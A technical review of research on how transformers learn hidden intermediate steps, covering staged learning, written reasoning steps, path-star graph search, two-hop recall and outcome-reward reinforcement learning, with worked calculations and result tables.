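In the puzzle game *Alchemy*, potions turn stones into other stones. Each round has its own "chemistry" of eight stones, which behave like the corners of a cube. The potions come in three pairs, one for each direction of the cube, and the two potions in a pair undo each other. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a transformer with about two million weights to infer a new chemistry from examples in the prompt. The model had to predict a potion's result by choosing among the 108 stones that can occur across all chemistries.

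In their first experiment, they left out all the examples for one pair of potions and then asked about one of those two. The remaining examples link the stones into two separate groups of four, and the answer is always in the group that doesn't contain the query stone. Let A mean that the model names a stone from the prompt, B that the stone is also in the correct group, and C that it is the right stone. Each event includes the next, so

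P(C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A and B)

The model first learned to choose among the eight stones in the prompt, which took about 100 epochs. By about epoch 240 it could find the right stone within the correct group, but it still chose between the groups roughly at random. It learned to choose the correct group by about epoch 320. Between those two points, the factors were roughly 1 for choosing a stone from the prompt, ½ for choosing the correct group and 1 for choosing the right stone within it, which gives an accuracy of 50 percent. The overall score alone would not show which factor was low.

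The model is late to choose the correct group because it can find likely neighbors of the query stone without knowing the whole cube. Every stone has a reward value, and neighboring stones have predictable values. Two of the query stone's three neighbors are in the wrong group, and for a while the model chose the correct group less often than chance. When the researchers hid the query stone's reward value at test time, the order of the last two stages reversed.

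These timings come from the fastest successful run for each of three seeds. All 54 runs, which used different settings, completed the first two stages, but only about 7 percent completed the third within 1,000 epochs.

### Combining known rules and recovering hidden ones

Saha and colleagues also compared two kinds of multi-step problem. In *composition*, the prompt shows the effect of each potion on its own, and the query applies two to five in a row. In *decomposition*, the prompt shows only the results of several potions in a row, and the query asks about one. The latent step in decomposition is to work out each potion's effect from these sequences.

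In both composition and decomposition, the model first narrowed its answers to the eight stones in the prompt. In composition, it then learned which stones the query could reach in the given number of steps, and finally which one was correct. The successful runs finished within 500 epochs whether the query had two potions or five. In decomposition, accuracy stalled at 12.5 percent, the score for picking one of the eight stones at random, and the stall lasted longer when the examples included more potions. Once the model learned which four stones a potion can produce, it quickly found the right one.

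Composition was therefore faster for longer sequences, but it wasn't always more reliable:

| Potions in a row | Composition runs that finished | Decomposition runs that finished | Length of decomposition prompt (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 100% | 581 |
| 3 | 48% | 44% | 1,253 |
| 4 | 70% | 30% | 2,021 |
| 5 | 30% | 13% | 3,605 |

With two potions, every decomposition run succeeded and most composition runs failed. Prompt length may also partly explain the growing delay in decomposition, because the composition prompts always had about 270 tokens. Zucchet and colleagues found that longer inputs lengthen the plateau. But on the task with rows of cells, Baherwani and colleagues found that showing more rows at first shortened the plateau, by providing more useful information, and then lengthened it. An experiment with a fixed prompt length would help separate the difficulty of recovering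 the rules from that of searching a longer prompt.

### Putting the parts in the prompt first

A prompt can also make the latent step easier by showing the parts of a task before the whole. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* by having a model compute the remainder when b^(a^x) is divided by 59, without telling it a or b. For a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the inner power a^x is 8, and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4.

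One model trained on prompts with a curriculum, such as ten examples of aˣ, ten of bˣ and then four of the full task. A comparison model trained on prompts with 24 examples of the full task, and on the simpler tasks in separate prompts. Both models were then tested on combinations of a and b that did not appear in training.

Both models reached high accuracy, but the curriculum model made fewer errors. It could often answer the first example of the full task, before the prompt had shown any solved example of that kind. Probes could read both b and the inner power from its activations, most clearly in the fifth and sixth of its eight layers. They recovered these values much less well from the comparison model, which suggests that it computed the answer in another way.

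To check whether the curriculum model used the parts, Lee and colleagues gave it examples for one pair of numbers and then asked about a different pair. Models trained with four or eight examples of the full task per prompt failed, and further examples of the new pair didn't help. A model trained with four examples of each part and 16 of the full task improved slightly as it saw more examples, so it could also learn the full task directly. This model had learned to solve the full task from many examples before it learned the parts, whereas the model trained with the ten-ten-four curriculum learned the parts first. The evidence from probes is only correlational, and the results come from two data seeds, but the mismatch test shows that the balance of examples in the prompt affects whether a model comes to depend on the intermediate step.

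## Does training on written-out steps remove the problem?

A prompt that shows the parts of a task can lead a model to use them, but doesn't force it to. A more direct remedy is to train the model to write each intermediate result before the answer, and to grade both. Developers do this when they train language models on worked solutions. It often works very well, but only if the written steps include the hard one and put it before anything that depends on it.

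If a model writes z and then y, its cross-entropy splits into two terms:

−log p(z, y|x) = −log p(z|x) − log p(y|x, z)

The first term scores the model's prediction of z directly, so that step is no longer hidden. The second scores the final step. Training normally uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. The model therefore learns the final step from the correct z even while it is still guessing z.

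Writing z down doesn't make a guess any cheaper, since guessing among K equally likely values still costs log K. What changes is the gradient. In the two-weight network, u reads a selector and v passes on what u has read, and neither weight learns while the other is zero. Suppose training also grades what u has read, by adding (1 − u)²/2 to the loss. Then

du/dt = (1 − uv)v + (1 − u)

When both weights are zero, this is 1 instead of 0, so the saddle is gone. The product uv now reaches one half after about 1.4 units of time, however small the starting weights are. Without the extra term, it took 6.9 units when both weights started at 0.001.

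A graded step can still be hard. If the clothing network had to write "same" or "different" before naming a garment, it would still have to compare the two digits. The comparison would be much easier if the network first wrote down each digit.

### Parity with and without written steps

The parity task shows how large the benefit can be. The input is d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The learner isn't told which k bits matter.

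Let g be how much the model's output changes when one weight changes slightly. Under squared error, the correct answers y affect the gradient for that weight only through the average of g·y. Parities of different subsets of bits are uncorrelated, so the squares of these averages, summed over all N possible subsets, add up to at most the average of g². For a typical subset, the useful part of the gradient is therefore at most 1/√N of the size of g. With 128 bits of which 64 matter, N is about 2.4 × 10³⁷, so the useful part is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ of the size of g, much smaller than ordinary rounding error.

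Wies and colleagues proved in 2023 that if every gradient contains a tiny, badly chosen error, no method that uses a polynomial number of gradients can do noticeably better than guessing on parity. Kim and Suzuki (2024) build on this theorem in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. The theorem concerns gradients averaged over the data, so other kinds of algorithms can still solve parity efficiently. Gaussian elimination, for instance, needs only about d examples.

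Kim and Suzuki then let the model write intermediate products. For eight relevant bits, it writes the products of four pairs, then multiplies those in pairs to get two more products, and then multiplies these two to get the answer. Each of the seven steps multiplies only two earlier values. They proved that a one-layer transformer trained with teacher forcing on all these steps can learn any parity in a single gradient update.

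In their model, attention forms a weighted average of earlier values, m = Σ sⱼxⱼ, and a fixed function turns m into an output of roughly −1 + cm² when m is small. If the correct product is x_a·x_b, the average of x_a·x_b·m² is 2s_a·s_b, because every other combination of bits averages to zero. The gradient therefore favors exactly the two positions that matter. With equal attention over 128 bits, the gradient for each of these positions is proportional to 2/128, which is weak but easy to measure.

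The researchers tailored this model to the task. Its attention depends only on position, and its fixed function already converts the average of two bits into their product. They also proved a result without teacher forcing, but it requires extra data that lets the model check its intermediate steps. In other set-ups, written steps may not be enough. In *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025), the gradient vanished when a one-layer transformer trained directly on the written steps of a parity task, and learning needed another loss to start.

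### When the answer leaves out the hard step

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task whose answer looks like a series of written steps but leaves out the computation that matters. In a *path-star graph*, several branches of equal length start from one node. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then names the start node and a goal node at the end of one branch. The model must write the path from start to goal. Every example has new random node labels, so the model can't learn a particular graph.

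The easy way to solve the task is to work backwards from the goal. Only one edge leads to the goal, and only one leads to the node before it, so a few lookups, which are the latent steps, trace the branch back to the start. But the model has to write the path forwards, so it must finish the trace before it writes the first node. The results of the lookups appear in the answer only after the first node, too late to help the model choose it.

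Teacher forcing also gives the model an easy way to predict the rest of the path. When the model predicts the third node, it already has the correct second node, so it only has to find the edge that leaves it. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. The cheat fails only for the first node after the start, because every branch has an edge from the start.

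To check that the models were copying, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node. With up to ten branches, the models followed the branch from that node to its end in at least 95 percent of cases, whether or not it led to the goal.

### How 84 percent accuracy can mean 20 percent

Take five branches and paths of five tokens, including the start node. The model copies the start from the prompt, guesses the first node after it with a one-in-five chance, and copies the other three. Its token accuracy under teacher forcing is

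(1 + 0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.84

but only 20 percent of its paths are completely correct. With d branches and l tokens, token accuracy is 1 − (1 − 1/d)/l, so it rises with the length of the path even though the model is no better at choosing a branch. With two branches and 20 tokens, it is 97.5 percent, while half of the paths are wrong.

The share of correct paths depends on how errors are distributed as well as on token accuracy. At 84 percent token accuracy, about 42 percent of paths would be correct if errors were independent and equally common at all five positions. If the errors all fell in the same few paths, 84 percent would be correct. The path-star model has the lowest possible number of correct paths for its token accuracy, because each wrong path contains only one error under teacher forcing.

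When the model writes the whole path by itself, a wrong first node leads it down the wrong branch, and only the start node matches the correct answer. Its average token accuracy is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 percent. A training curve of teacher-forced accuracy does not show this.

### The first node by itself

Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model, to predict the first node and nothing else. This removes the opportunity to copy. The model still did no better than chance, whereas writing the path backwards made the task easy:

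| Branches | Chance | Whole path, forwards | First node alone | Whole path, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 99.9% |

These figures are for new graphs with five-node paths. The pretrained model usually fitted its 200,000 training examples perfectly, including the first nodes, so it had memorised them. The guessing therefore shows up only on new examples, unlike in the clothing task, where the stalled networks had a high training loss. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level accuracy on path-star graphs of several sizes.

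The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of partial credit. If the trace takes four lookups and the network could learn any of ten operations for each, there are 10,000 combinations. A single wrong operation makes the first node arbitrary, so the loss doesn't reflect that the other three were right. The researchers admit that this count is too pessimistic for their own task, where all the lookups are the same operation. A network inclined to repeat one operation would have only ten candidates to try.

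### Does copying cause the failure?

The model still fails in the test with the first node alone, where it has nothing to copy. This is evidence against the idea that the copying shortcut itself stops the model from learning to search. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that copying does harm by removing supervision. The later nodes could have helped the model learn to trace a branch, but once it can copy them, it learns nothing more from them.

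One test of this is "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier nodes with a meaningless token, so the model has to work out every node from the graph. GPT-2 Large reached 99 percent accuracy with five branches and 98 percent with ten, and it learned the later nodes first, as expected if it works backwards from the goal. But it failed with 20 branches or 20-node paths, and the smaller models failed on almost everything.

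In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) agrees that the first node is hard by itself but argues that copying doesn't explain why. None of 11 small transformers learned to predict it, even with two branches. Frydenlund attributes the failure to the way the task presents the graph and to the models' tendency to overfit. When the prompt kept each branch's edges together and put the question before the graph, every run succeeded with ordinary teacher forcing. However, this layout makes the task much easier because the correct first node is always a fixed number of positions before the goal. With shuffled edges, a transformer in which all positions can read one another learned the task in nearly every run, but the usual kind, in which each position can read only earlier ones, never did.

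The usual kind of training succeeded with modified data in a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025). The models received new graphs throughout training, so they couldn't memorise them, and they still failed on the original task with only nine nodes. They could learn small graphs when training included paths of different lengths, or when the question sometimes named a node partway along the branch as the goal. Copying remains possible in both cases, but these changes add easier versions of the search. A goal one edge from the start needs no tracing, a goal two edges away needs one lookup, and each further edge adds another lookup.

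These results suggest that copying alone is unlikely to cause the failure. They fit the view that copying removes useful supervision, since other supervision can replace what is lost. Frydenlund does not settle whether a shortcut the model has already learned also does active harm. The remedies stopped working as the graphs grew, so they show that a model can learn the task through next-token training, but not that it does so reliably.

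Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in another way in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*. They trained models to predict several future tokens at once, which makes copying less useful. On graphs with two five-node branches, ordinary training stayed at 50 percent with any amount of data, while predicting one extra token reached 100 percent. They then used trees that branch at every node before the goal, so the previous node never determines the next. Ordinary training made progress on these trees, which suggests that copying had been part of the problem. Predicting extra tokens still worked better in most settings, so blocking the shortcut can't be its only benefit.

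Their analysis of a two-layer transformer suggests that the extra prediction also trains the first layer to find the goal, even before the second layer has learned anything. This is because the extra prediction is the goal when the model is about to write the first node of a three-node path. Once the first layer finds the goal, the second layer can find the edge that leads there. The loss on the extra prediction plays the same role as the term (1 − u)²/2 in the two-weight network.

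### Which written steps help

Adding a scratchpad, a space for intermediate text, doesn't automatically supply the missing step. In one of Frydenlund's experiments, the model had to write the first and last node of every branch before giving the path. It learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. The models found all the first and last nodes and could sort them, but couldn't tell which ones belonged to the same branch. This scratchpad leaves out the nodes in between, so the model must still trace each branch without writing it out to match the ends. When the model instead wrote the branch backwards from the goal, it learned easily.

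Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how much difference the backward trace makes. They trained models to name only the first node, using graphs of one fixed depth at a time, where depth is the number of nodes in a branch after the start. They counted a depth as learned if accuracy was detectably above chance for at least one number of branches.

| Model and training | Greatest depth learned |
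|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 3 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt, reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Model trained to write the backward trace | At least 20 |

The model that wrote the trace needed only 20 training updates, and the greatest depth the researchers tried was also 20. Bachmann and Nagarajan's five-node paths have a depth of 4, just beyond what the small transformer could learn, so the two sets of results agree. A model can learn the first node without written steps, but only when few lookups separate that node from the goal.

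Models trained directly on searches at depths of six to eight never did better than guessing, but some that had learned a shallower task stayed above chance up to a depth of eight. At least part of the difficulty in training was therefore finding the search method rather than carrying it out.

A model can also write out a search that includes mistakes. In *depth-first search*, the model follows a branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back and tries another. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn this from traces that include the backtracking, and that the learned search works on new graphs. Each move depends only on the current node, its edges and the nodes already visited, so the model never has to predict which branch is right. However, the answer is longer. With five branches of four nodes each,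 the model explores two wrong branches on average and needs eight moves to enter and leave each one, so it writes an average of 20 nodes after the start instead of 4.

The proof depends on specially constructed training data and covers only some of the attention weights. Frydenlund reports a 2025 experiment in which Saparov and colleagues gave transformers a depth-first scratchpad, and learning still got worse as the graphs grew.

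### Learning the search without writing it

If the main obstacle is finding the method, starting with easier examples may work as well as training on written steps. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose the next step of a proof without writing anything first. They measured difficulty by *lookahead*, the number of steps a search must look ahead to tell the right choice from the wrong one. They started with a lookahead of at most 8 and raised the limit by 8 whenever the model reached 98 percent accuracy.

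Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, reached 98 percent on problems with a lookahead of up to 256 when training raised the difficulty in stages. With the same amount of computation but the full range of difficulties from the start, it stalled at about 45 percent. Both methods worked for lookaheads of up to 128, but staged training reduced the computation needed by between a fifth and a little over half. The stages had to be small. When each stage raised the lookahead limit by 64, training stalled at 128.

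Depths of five or seven therefore reflect training on a single hard depth, or no special training for GPT-5.4, rather than a limit on what transformers can compute in one pass. Staged training may also have limits, because progress slowed as the lookahead grew. Curves fitted to three Pythia models level off at 51, 82 and 235, with higher values for larger models.

Written steps can also serve as a temporary aid. Xu and colleagues first trained their small transformer to write the backward trace, then gradually removed the written steps. The model eventually solved two-branch graphs perfectly to a depth of six without writing any steps, twice the depth it could learn directly. This worked less well on graphs with more branches.

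### Knowing two facts without combining them

Two-hop questions raise the same problem for facts stored in a model's weights. To answer "Where was the author of this book born?", a model has to recall the author and then the author's birthplace. Recalling the author is the latent step, since the author's name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that the models couldn't have seen the combined answers before. The models learned the separate facts and could combine them when they wrote out the intermediate answer. When they had to answer immediately and the two facts came from separate training documents, their accuracy and loss were no better than chance.

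Models could make two lookups in one pass, without writing the middle answer, when both facts appeared in the same document or in the prompt, so the failure wasn't general. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. The likely difficulty is that learning two facts separately never requires a model to use the result of one lookup as the input to another. Writing the middle answer solves this, because the second question then looks like one the model has already learned to answer. Researchers can edit the text to test separately whether a model relies on what it has written.

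Theory supports this in a simple case. A 2024 analysis by Zhu and colleagues, cited by Kim and Suzuki, found that a one-layer transformer trained on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" does not learn that A leads to C. Larger networks can learn to combine facts without writing out the steps, but a 2024 study cited by Huang, Nickell and colleagues found that this required training well past the point where the network fitted its data, as in grokking.

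### Weak gradients in long chains

In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) offer a more general explanation of why written steps help. They argue that common local patterns, such as punctuation in computer code, dominate the gradient early in training and draw the model's attention. Softmax then weakens the signal from anything else, much as it did for the digits in the clothing task. In a long chain of dependencies, the signal from the final answer also has to pass through every later link to reach an earlier one. Grading a written step gives that link its own gradient, which doesn't depend on whether the rest of the chain works.

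They measured these gradients in Pythia-160M at three points in its training, using chains in which each item refers to the one before. When the model had to give the final answer directly, the gradient pointed less clearly to the correct source as the chain grew longer. With written steps, it stayed clear at every length. This matches the theory, but they compared gradients in existing checkpoints and didn't train one model with written steps and another without. Predicting a written step is also easier than predicting the final answer directly, so part of the difference in clarity is to be expected.

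The evidence that local patterns delay learning is more direct. Zhao and Du trained a small transformer on artificial code, and it learned to follow variables sooner when they blocked the gradients from symbols such as equals signs and semicolons. Removing the symbols from the code also shortened the plateau, while adding noise to the variables' gradients lengthened it.

They used the same idea to grade a step without having the model write it, by adding a loss that rewards certain attention heads for attending to the place where a variable was defined. On a test in which Llama-3.1-8B had to fill in a missing variable in Python code, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 33.5 to 34.3 percent, and fine-tuning with the extra loss raised it to 36.2 percent.

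## When does rewarding only the final answer teach the wrong intermediate step?

Developers can grade each written step only if they know the correct steps. Often they know only the correct answer, so they let the model write any steps and reward it when the answer is right. This outcome reward can still teach the correct steps, because a correct step usually makes a correct answer more likely. When a correct step makes a correct answer less likely, training pushes the model towards a wrong step. Barzilai and colleagues worked out when each case occurs in a simplified model of reasoning.

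In their setup, a chain of thought has a fixed number of steps, S. At each step, the model chooses one operation from a fixed list, and that operation computes the next token from the text so far. These choices are the latent steps. Training changes how likely the model is to choose each operation at each step, but not what the operations do. A verifier checks the final output and returns a reward of 1 or 0.

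### The task-advantage ratio

Barzilai and colleagues call the operations "tasks". The *task-advantage ratio* of an operation at a given step is

ρ = P(reward | the model chooses the operation) / P(reward | it chooses another one)

If 30 percent of attempts succeed with the operation and 20 percent without it, the ratio is 1.5.

Training keeps the successful attempts and makes the choices in them more likely. Let a be the probability that the model chooses the operation, and a⁺ the share of successful attempts that contain it. Softmax turns a score for each operation into a probability, and the expected change in the operation's score is proportional to

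a⁺ − a = a⁺ · (1 − a) · (1 − 1/ρ)

The left side compares how common the operation is among successes with how common it is overall. On the right side, the factor 1 − 1/ρ is positive if ρ is above 1, making the operation more likely, and negative if ρ is below 1, making it less likely. The factor 1 − a shrinks as the model comes to choose the operation every time. The factor a⁺ makes learning slow for an operation that rarely appears in successful attempts. For example, if ρ = 1.5, the change is about 70 times smaller for an operation the model chooses 0.2 percent of the time than for one it chooses 20 percent of the time.

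The formula has no term for whether the operation is correct. Training reinforces a step only if that step makes a reward more likely, given how the model currently handles the other steps. A correct step can therefore have a ratio above 1 in one model and below 1 in another.

### Two choices in a row

The earlier two-choice example shows how this happens. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, equally often, and the model writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. The verifier always accepts 1, 1. It accepts 2, 2 only if the prompt is 1, and it rejects everything else. Writing 1 is the right operation at both steps because only 1, 1 earns the reward on every prompt.

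Suppose the model chooses the right operation with probability p at each step. Both choices are right with probability p², and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², which earns the reward half the time:

expected reward = p² + (1 − p)²/2

If one choice is right, the model earns the reward only if the other is right too, which has probability p. If one choice is wrong, the other must also be wrong and the prompt must be 1, which has probability (1 − p)/2. The ratio for the right operation is therefore

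ρ = 2p / (1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 1/3, which is why the outcome changes there. The slope of the expected reward is 3p − 1, so the expected reward is also lowest at p = 1/3.

| Starting p | Starting reward | Ratio | Final p | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.340 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

The two starting models differ by only half a percentage point in reward, so their scores before training barely help predict the outcome. The reward also rises at first in both runs, but in the run that starts at 0.3, it rises because the model is learning to make the wrong choice every time.

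The proof assumes very large batches but allows any learning rate. In simulations with 256 samples per batch, Barzilai and colleagues found the same threshold.

A reward of one half is a true local optimum here. If the two steps have separate probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being right, the expected reward is

1/2 − (p₁ + p₂)/2 + (3/2)·p₁p₂

At p₁ = p₂ = 0, a small increase in either probability lowers the reward. The benefit of getting both right appears only in the product term, which is negligible when both probabilities are small. If they rise together, the reward falls below its starting value of one half and doesn't return to it until both reach 2/3. More training therefore only makes the wrong choices more certain, unlike at the saddle of the two-weight network.

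The formula also shows how one weak step can undermine another. Suppose the first choice is right 60 percent of the time and the second only 20 percent. A right first choice earns the reward with probability 0.2 and a wrong one with probability 0.4, so the first step's ratio is 0.5. Training at first makes this step worse, because a right first choice doesn't fit the mistake that usually follows.

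### How much depends on the assumptions?

The proof assumes that training uses only successful attempts and has no KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting policy. It also assumes that the choice at each step depends on the step's position but not on what the model has already written. Changing these assumptions one at a time and redoing the calculation with exact averages often removes the failure:

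| Change to the example | Result when p starts at 0.3 |
|---|---|
| None | Reward ends at 0.5 |
| Sample each prompt until an attempt succeeds | Reward ends at 1 |
| Scale the rewards as in GRPO | Reward ends at 1 |
| Let the second choice depend on the first | Reward ends at 1 |
| Add a KL penalty | p settles between 0 and 0.3 |

The first change matters because the paper describes the sampling in two inconsistent ways. In its description of training, each prompt is resampled until an attempt succeeds, but the proof uses samples from the pool of all successful attempts, which gives more weight to prompts on which the model succeeds more often. With resampling, half of the successful attempts would come from the prompt 2, where only the right choices work. When p is 0.3, the right operation would then appear in 58 percent of the training samples, and training would reinforce it.

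For each prompt, GRPO usually subtracts the average reward and then divides by the standard deviation. The division gives more weight to prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. With large groups, it lowers the threshold from 1/3 to 1/4. The local optimum is still there, but fewer starting models end up at it.

The most realistic change is probably to let the second choice depend on the first, since a language model's output depends on what it has already written. The model can then learn to follow a right first choice with a right second one, and a wrong first choice with a wrong second one. Once it does, a right first choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns only one half, so the first choice improves too. In the calculation, the probability of a right first choice dips from 0.30 to about 0.29 before it rises. A model that starts out much worse could still be stuck for a long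 time, because it would rarely make the right first choice and so would get little practice at the second choice that should follow it.

A KL penalty doesn't help here because it pulls the model back towards its starting point of 0.3, which is already on the wrong side of the threshold.

The assumption that skills are fixed is harder to test with a calculation. Barzilai and colleagues justify it with evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selects among skills a model learned earlier. But in many of the tasks described above, such as comparing two digits, the network first had to learn the operation, which the theory doesn't cover. Barzilai and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can measure the ratio in a real language model or predict it before training. The example proves that an outcome reward can teach a wrong step, but not that this is common.

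### A faint advantage or a clear one

An outcome reward can also favour the right step so weakly that training barely reinforces it. One example is parity, which is hard to learn in supervised training without written steps. The right answer is the product of an unknown subset of d bits. The model goes through the bits and decides whether to multiply each one into a running product or skip it.

If the model makes even one wrong decision, its answer is unrelated to the right one and is correct half the time. A right decision about one bit therefore helps only if the other d − 1 decisions are right too. For a model that starts by deciding at random, this has probability 1/2^(d−1), so the ratio is

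ρ = 1 + 1/2^(d−1)

With ten bits, the success rate is about 50.1 percent after a right decision and 50 percent after a wrong one. It would take about a million attempts for the standard error to shrink to the size of this difference. With 20 bits, it would take about a trillion.

Parity therefore produces a plateau, not a local optimum. The ratio never falls below 1, so the average update always points the right way, and the advantage grows as the model improves. With ten bits, the ratio reaches 1.39 once the model makes each of the other decisions correctly 90 percent of the time, but that accuracy is difficult to reach.

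Barzilai and colleagues contrast parity with tasks in which each correct step helps by itself. Suppose that every wrong operation multiplies the chance of success by λ, whatever the model does at the other steps. A right operation then makes success 1/λ times as likely as a wrong one, however long the chain is. This ratio is 2 if the model recovers from half of its mistakes, and 1.11 if it recovers from 90 percent of them.

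They proved that training succeeds if, at every step, the right operation has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every wrong operation has a ratio below 1. This must hold for the starting model and for every policy that is at least as likely as that model to choose the right operation at each step. The number of updates needed for this guarantee is proportional to (1 + 1/α)·S², apart from a logarithmic factor, so a chain twice as long needs about four times as many. The number is also larger if the starting model rarely chooses some of the right operations.

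This bound makes long chains look easier than they are. The batch size in the proof also grows with the square of the length. The proof counts only successful attempts, so the theorem describes how quickly a model learns from its successes and leaves out the time it takes to find them. If a model starts with an even chance of choosing the right operation at each step and recovers from half of its mistakes, its success rate over S steps is 0.75^S. That is 5.6 percent for ten steps but only about one in 1.8 million for fifty.

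Rewarding each step removes the difficulty with parity. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, studied a one-layer transformer that writes intermediate products before its answer. They score each product against the values the model had just written, so a later step can earn credit even after an earlier mistake. They proved that the model can then learn the whole chain in a single update, as it can with teacher forcing.

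The paper also analyses supervised training in which the model continues from its own earlier steps while the loss compares each step with a fixed correct one. The model needs one update per step, because the correct version of a later step is useful only once the earlier steps are right. Learning therefore depends on whether each step gets useful feedback, not on whether the training is supervised or uses rewards. The paper's transformer has an easier problem than a real one, though, because a built-in mask determines which earlier steps each new step can draw on.

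### Which training examples make the right step pay?

The advantage of a right step also depends on the examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task much like the path-star graph. The prompt lists the edges of two separate chains of n nodes and then names a starting node. The model writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns the reward only if that chain contains the starting node.

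If the model jumps to a distant node along the way, it loses track of its chain and is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose it moves to the next node with probability 0.8 and jumps otherwise. With k moves left, a forward move leads to a reward with probability ½(1 + 0.8^(k−1)), compared with ½ for a jump. The ratio is then

ρ = 1 + 0.8^(k−1)

This is 1.8 with two moves left, 1.13 with ten and 1.002 with thirty. The signal is therefore clear for a short chain but almost as weak as parity's for a long one. Moving to the next node is the same operation in both, so what the model learns near the end of a chain also helps it further back. The model of Barzilai and colleagues has no such transfer, because it learns each step separately.

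Ran-Milo and colleagues proved both parts of this for a one-layer transformer with linear attention. If a fixed share of the training examples start within a few moves of the end, training time grows at most with the square of n, and the model learns to handle any starting node. If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's outputs hardly change for a time that grows exponentially with n. The proofs assume exact gradients, train only the attention weights, and start from a model that already prefers forward moves to backward ones.

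A model can get a high reward without taking the direct route, because wandering back and forth along the right chain also eventually leads to the right end. But with easy examples, training led to the direct route. In experiments that dropped most of the theory's assumptions, one-layer transformers reached the right end of 12-node chains 99.3 percent of the time and went straight there in 94.2 percent of cases.

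They then trained two language models with GRPO on systems of equations. Each problem had 15 variables that could be 0 or 1, with the equations in random order, and the model had to find the value of one of them. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. A problem's difficulty was the length of the longest chain of equations leading to the answer, which was 14 for all 1,000 test problems.

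| Lengths in the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The models trained only on the hardest problems scored about 50 percent, the partial-solution score for this task. A model can get that score by learning to give an answer in the right form and guessing between 0 and 1. The rewards varied, as they do for any policy that guesses between two answers, but they contained almost no information about which steps were right.

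Variety in difficulty alone doesn't explain the improvement. Qwen reached 96.8 percent when trained on problems from three widely spaced levels of difficulty, but only 52.9 percent when trained on problems from the three hardest levels. Training only on very easy problems didn't carry over to the hardest ones.

The result also held for a small model that had already learned from worked solutions with up to ten operations. After training only on problems with 20 operations, it found the right answer at least once in 128 attempts for 43 percent of problems of that length, compared with 85 percent after training on problems with 10 to 20 operations. These figures measure something different from the accuracies in the table, and 43 percent isn't a guessing rate.

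Ran-Milo and colleagues had another language model judge 100 correct solutions to a simpler version of the equation task, and it classified 98 as tracing the equations back from the target and then computing forward. Rewarding only the final answer had apparently led the model to a sensible method. But the runs on hard problems lasted only 800 updates, so it's unclear whether longer training would have got those models past 50 percent.

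### Earlier and more general accounts of plateaus

Researchers had explained some plateaus in reinforcement learning before they applied it to chains of thought. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied a policy that faces two situations, each with its own correct action, and uses one shared weight for both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of the correct action in each situation. Training changes the first at the rate

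dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

The positive term comes from learning in the first situation, and the negative term comes from interference through the shared weight as the policy learns the second. At J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.5, the rate is −0.006, so the policy gets worse in the first situation as it improves in the second. Once it has mastered the second, the interference stops, but J₁ may be so small by then that the policy is close to the saddle point at J₁ = 0 and J₂ = 1, where learning is very slow.

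The supervised version of this problem has the same conflict over the shared weight but no plateau, because each example supplies the correct action however unlikely the policy is to take it. In reinforcement learning, the policy has to take the action before it can learn from the reward. Choosing actions at random during training also removed the plateaus, because the policy then tried the right action often enough. In simulations with eight situations, the policy often learned them one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

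Schaul and colleagues suspected that this causes some of the plateaus in learning video games, where a player needs several skills that may conflict. Their theory explains why a policy learns one thing at a time, but not why it would learn a wrong intermediate step. Every situation in the theory has its own reward, and no step is hidden.

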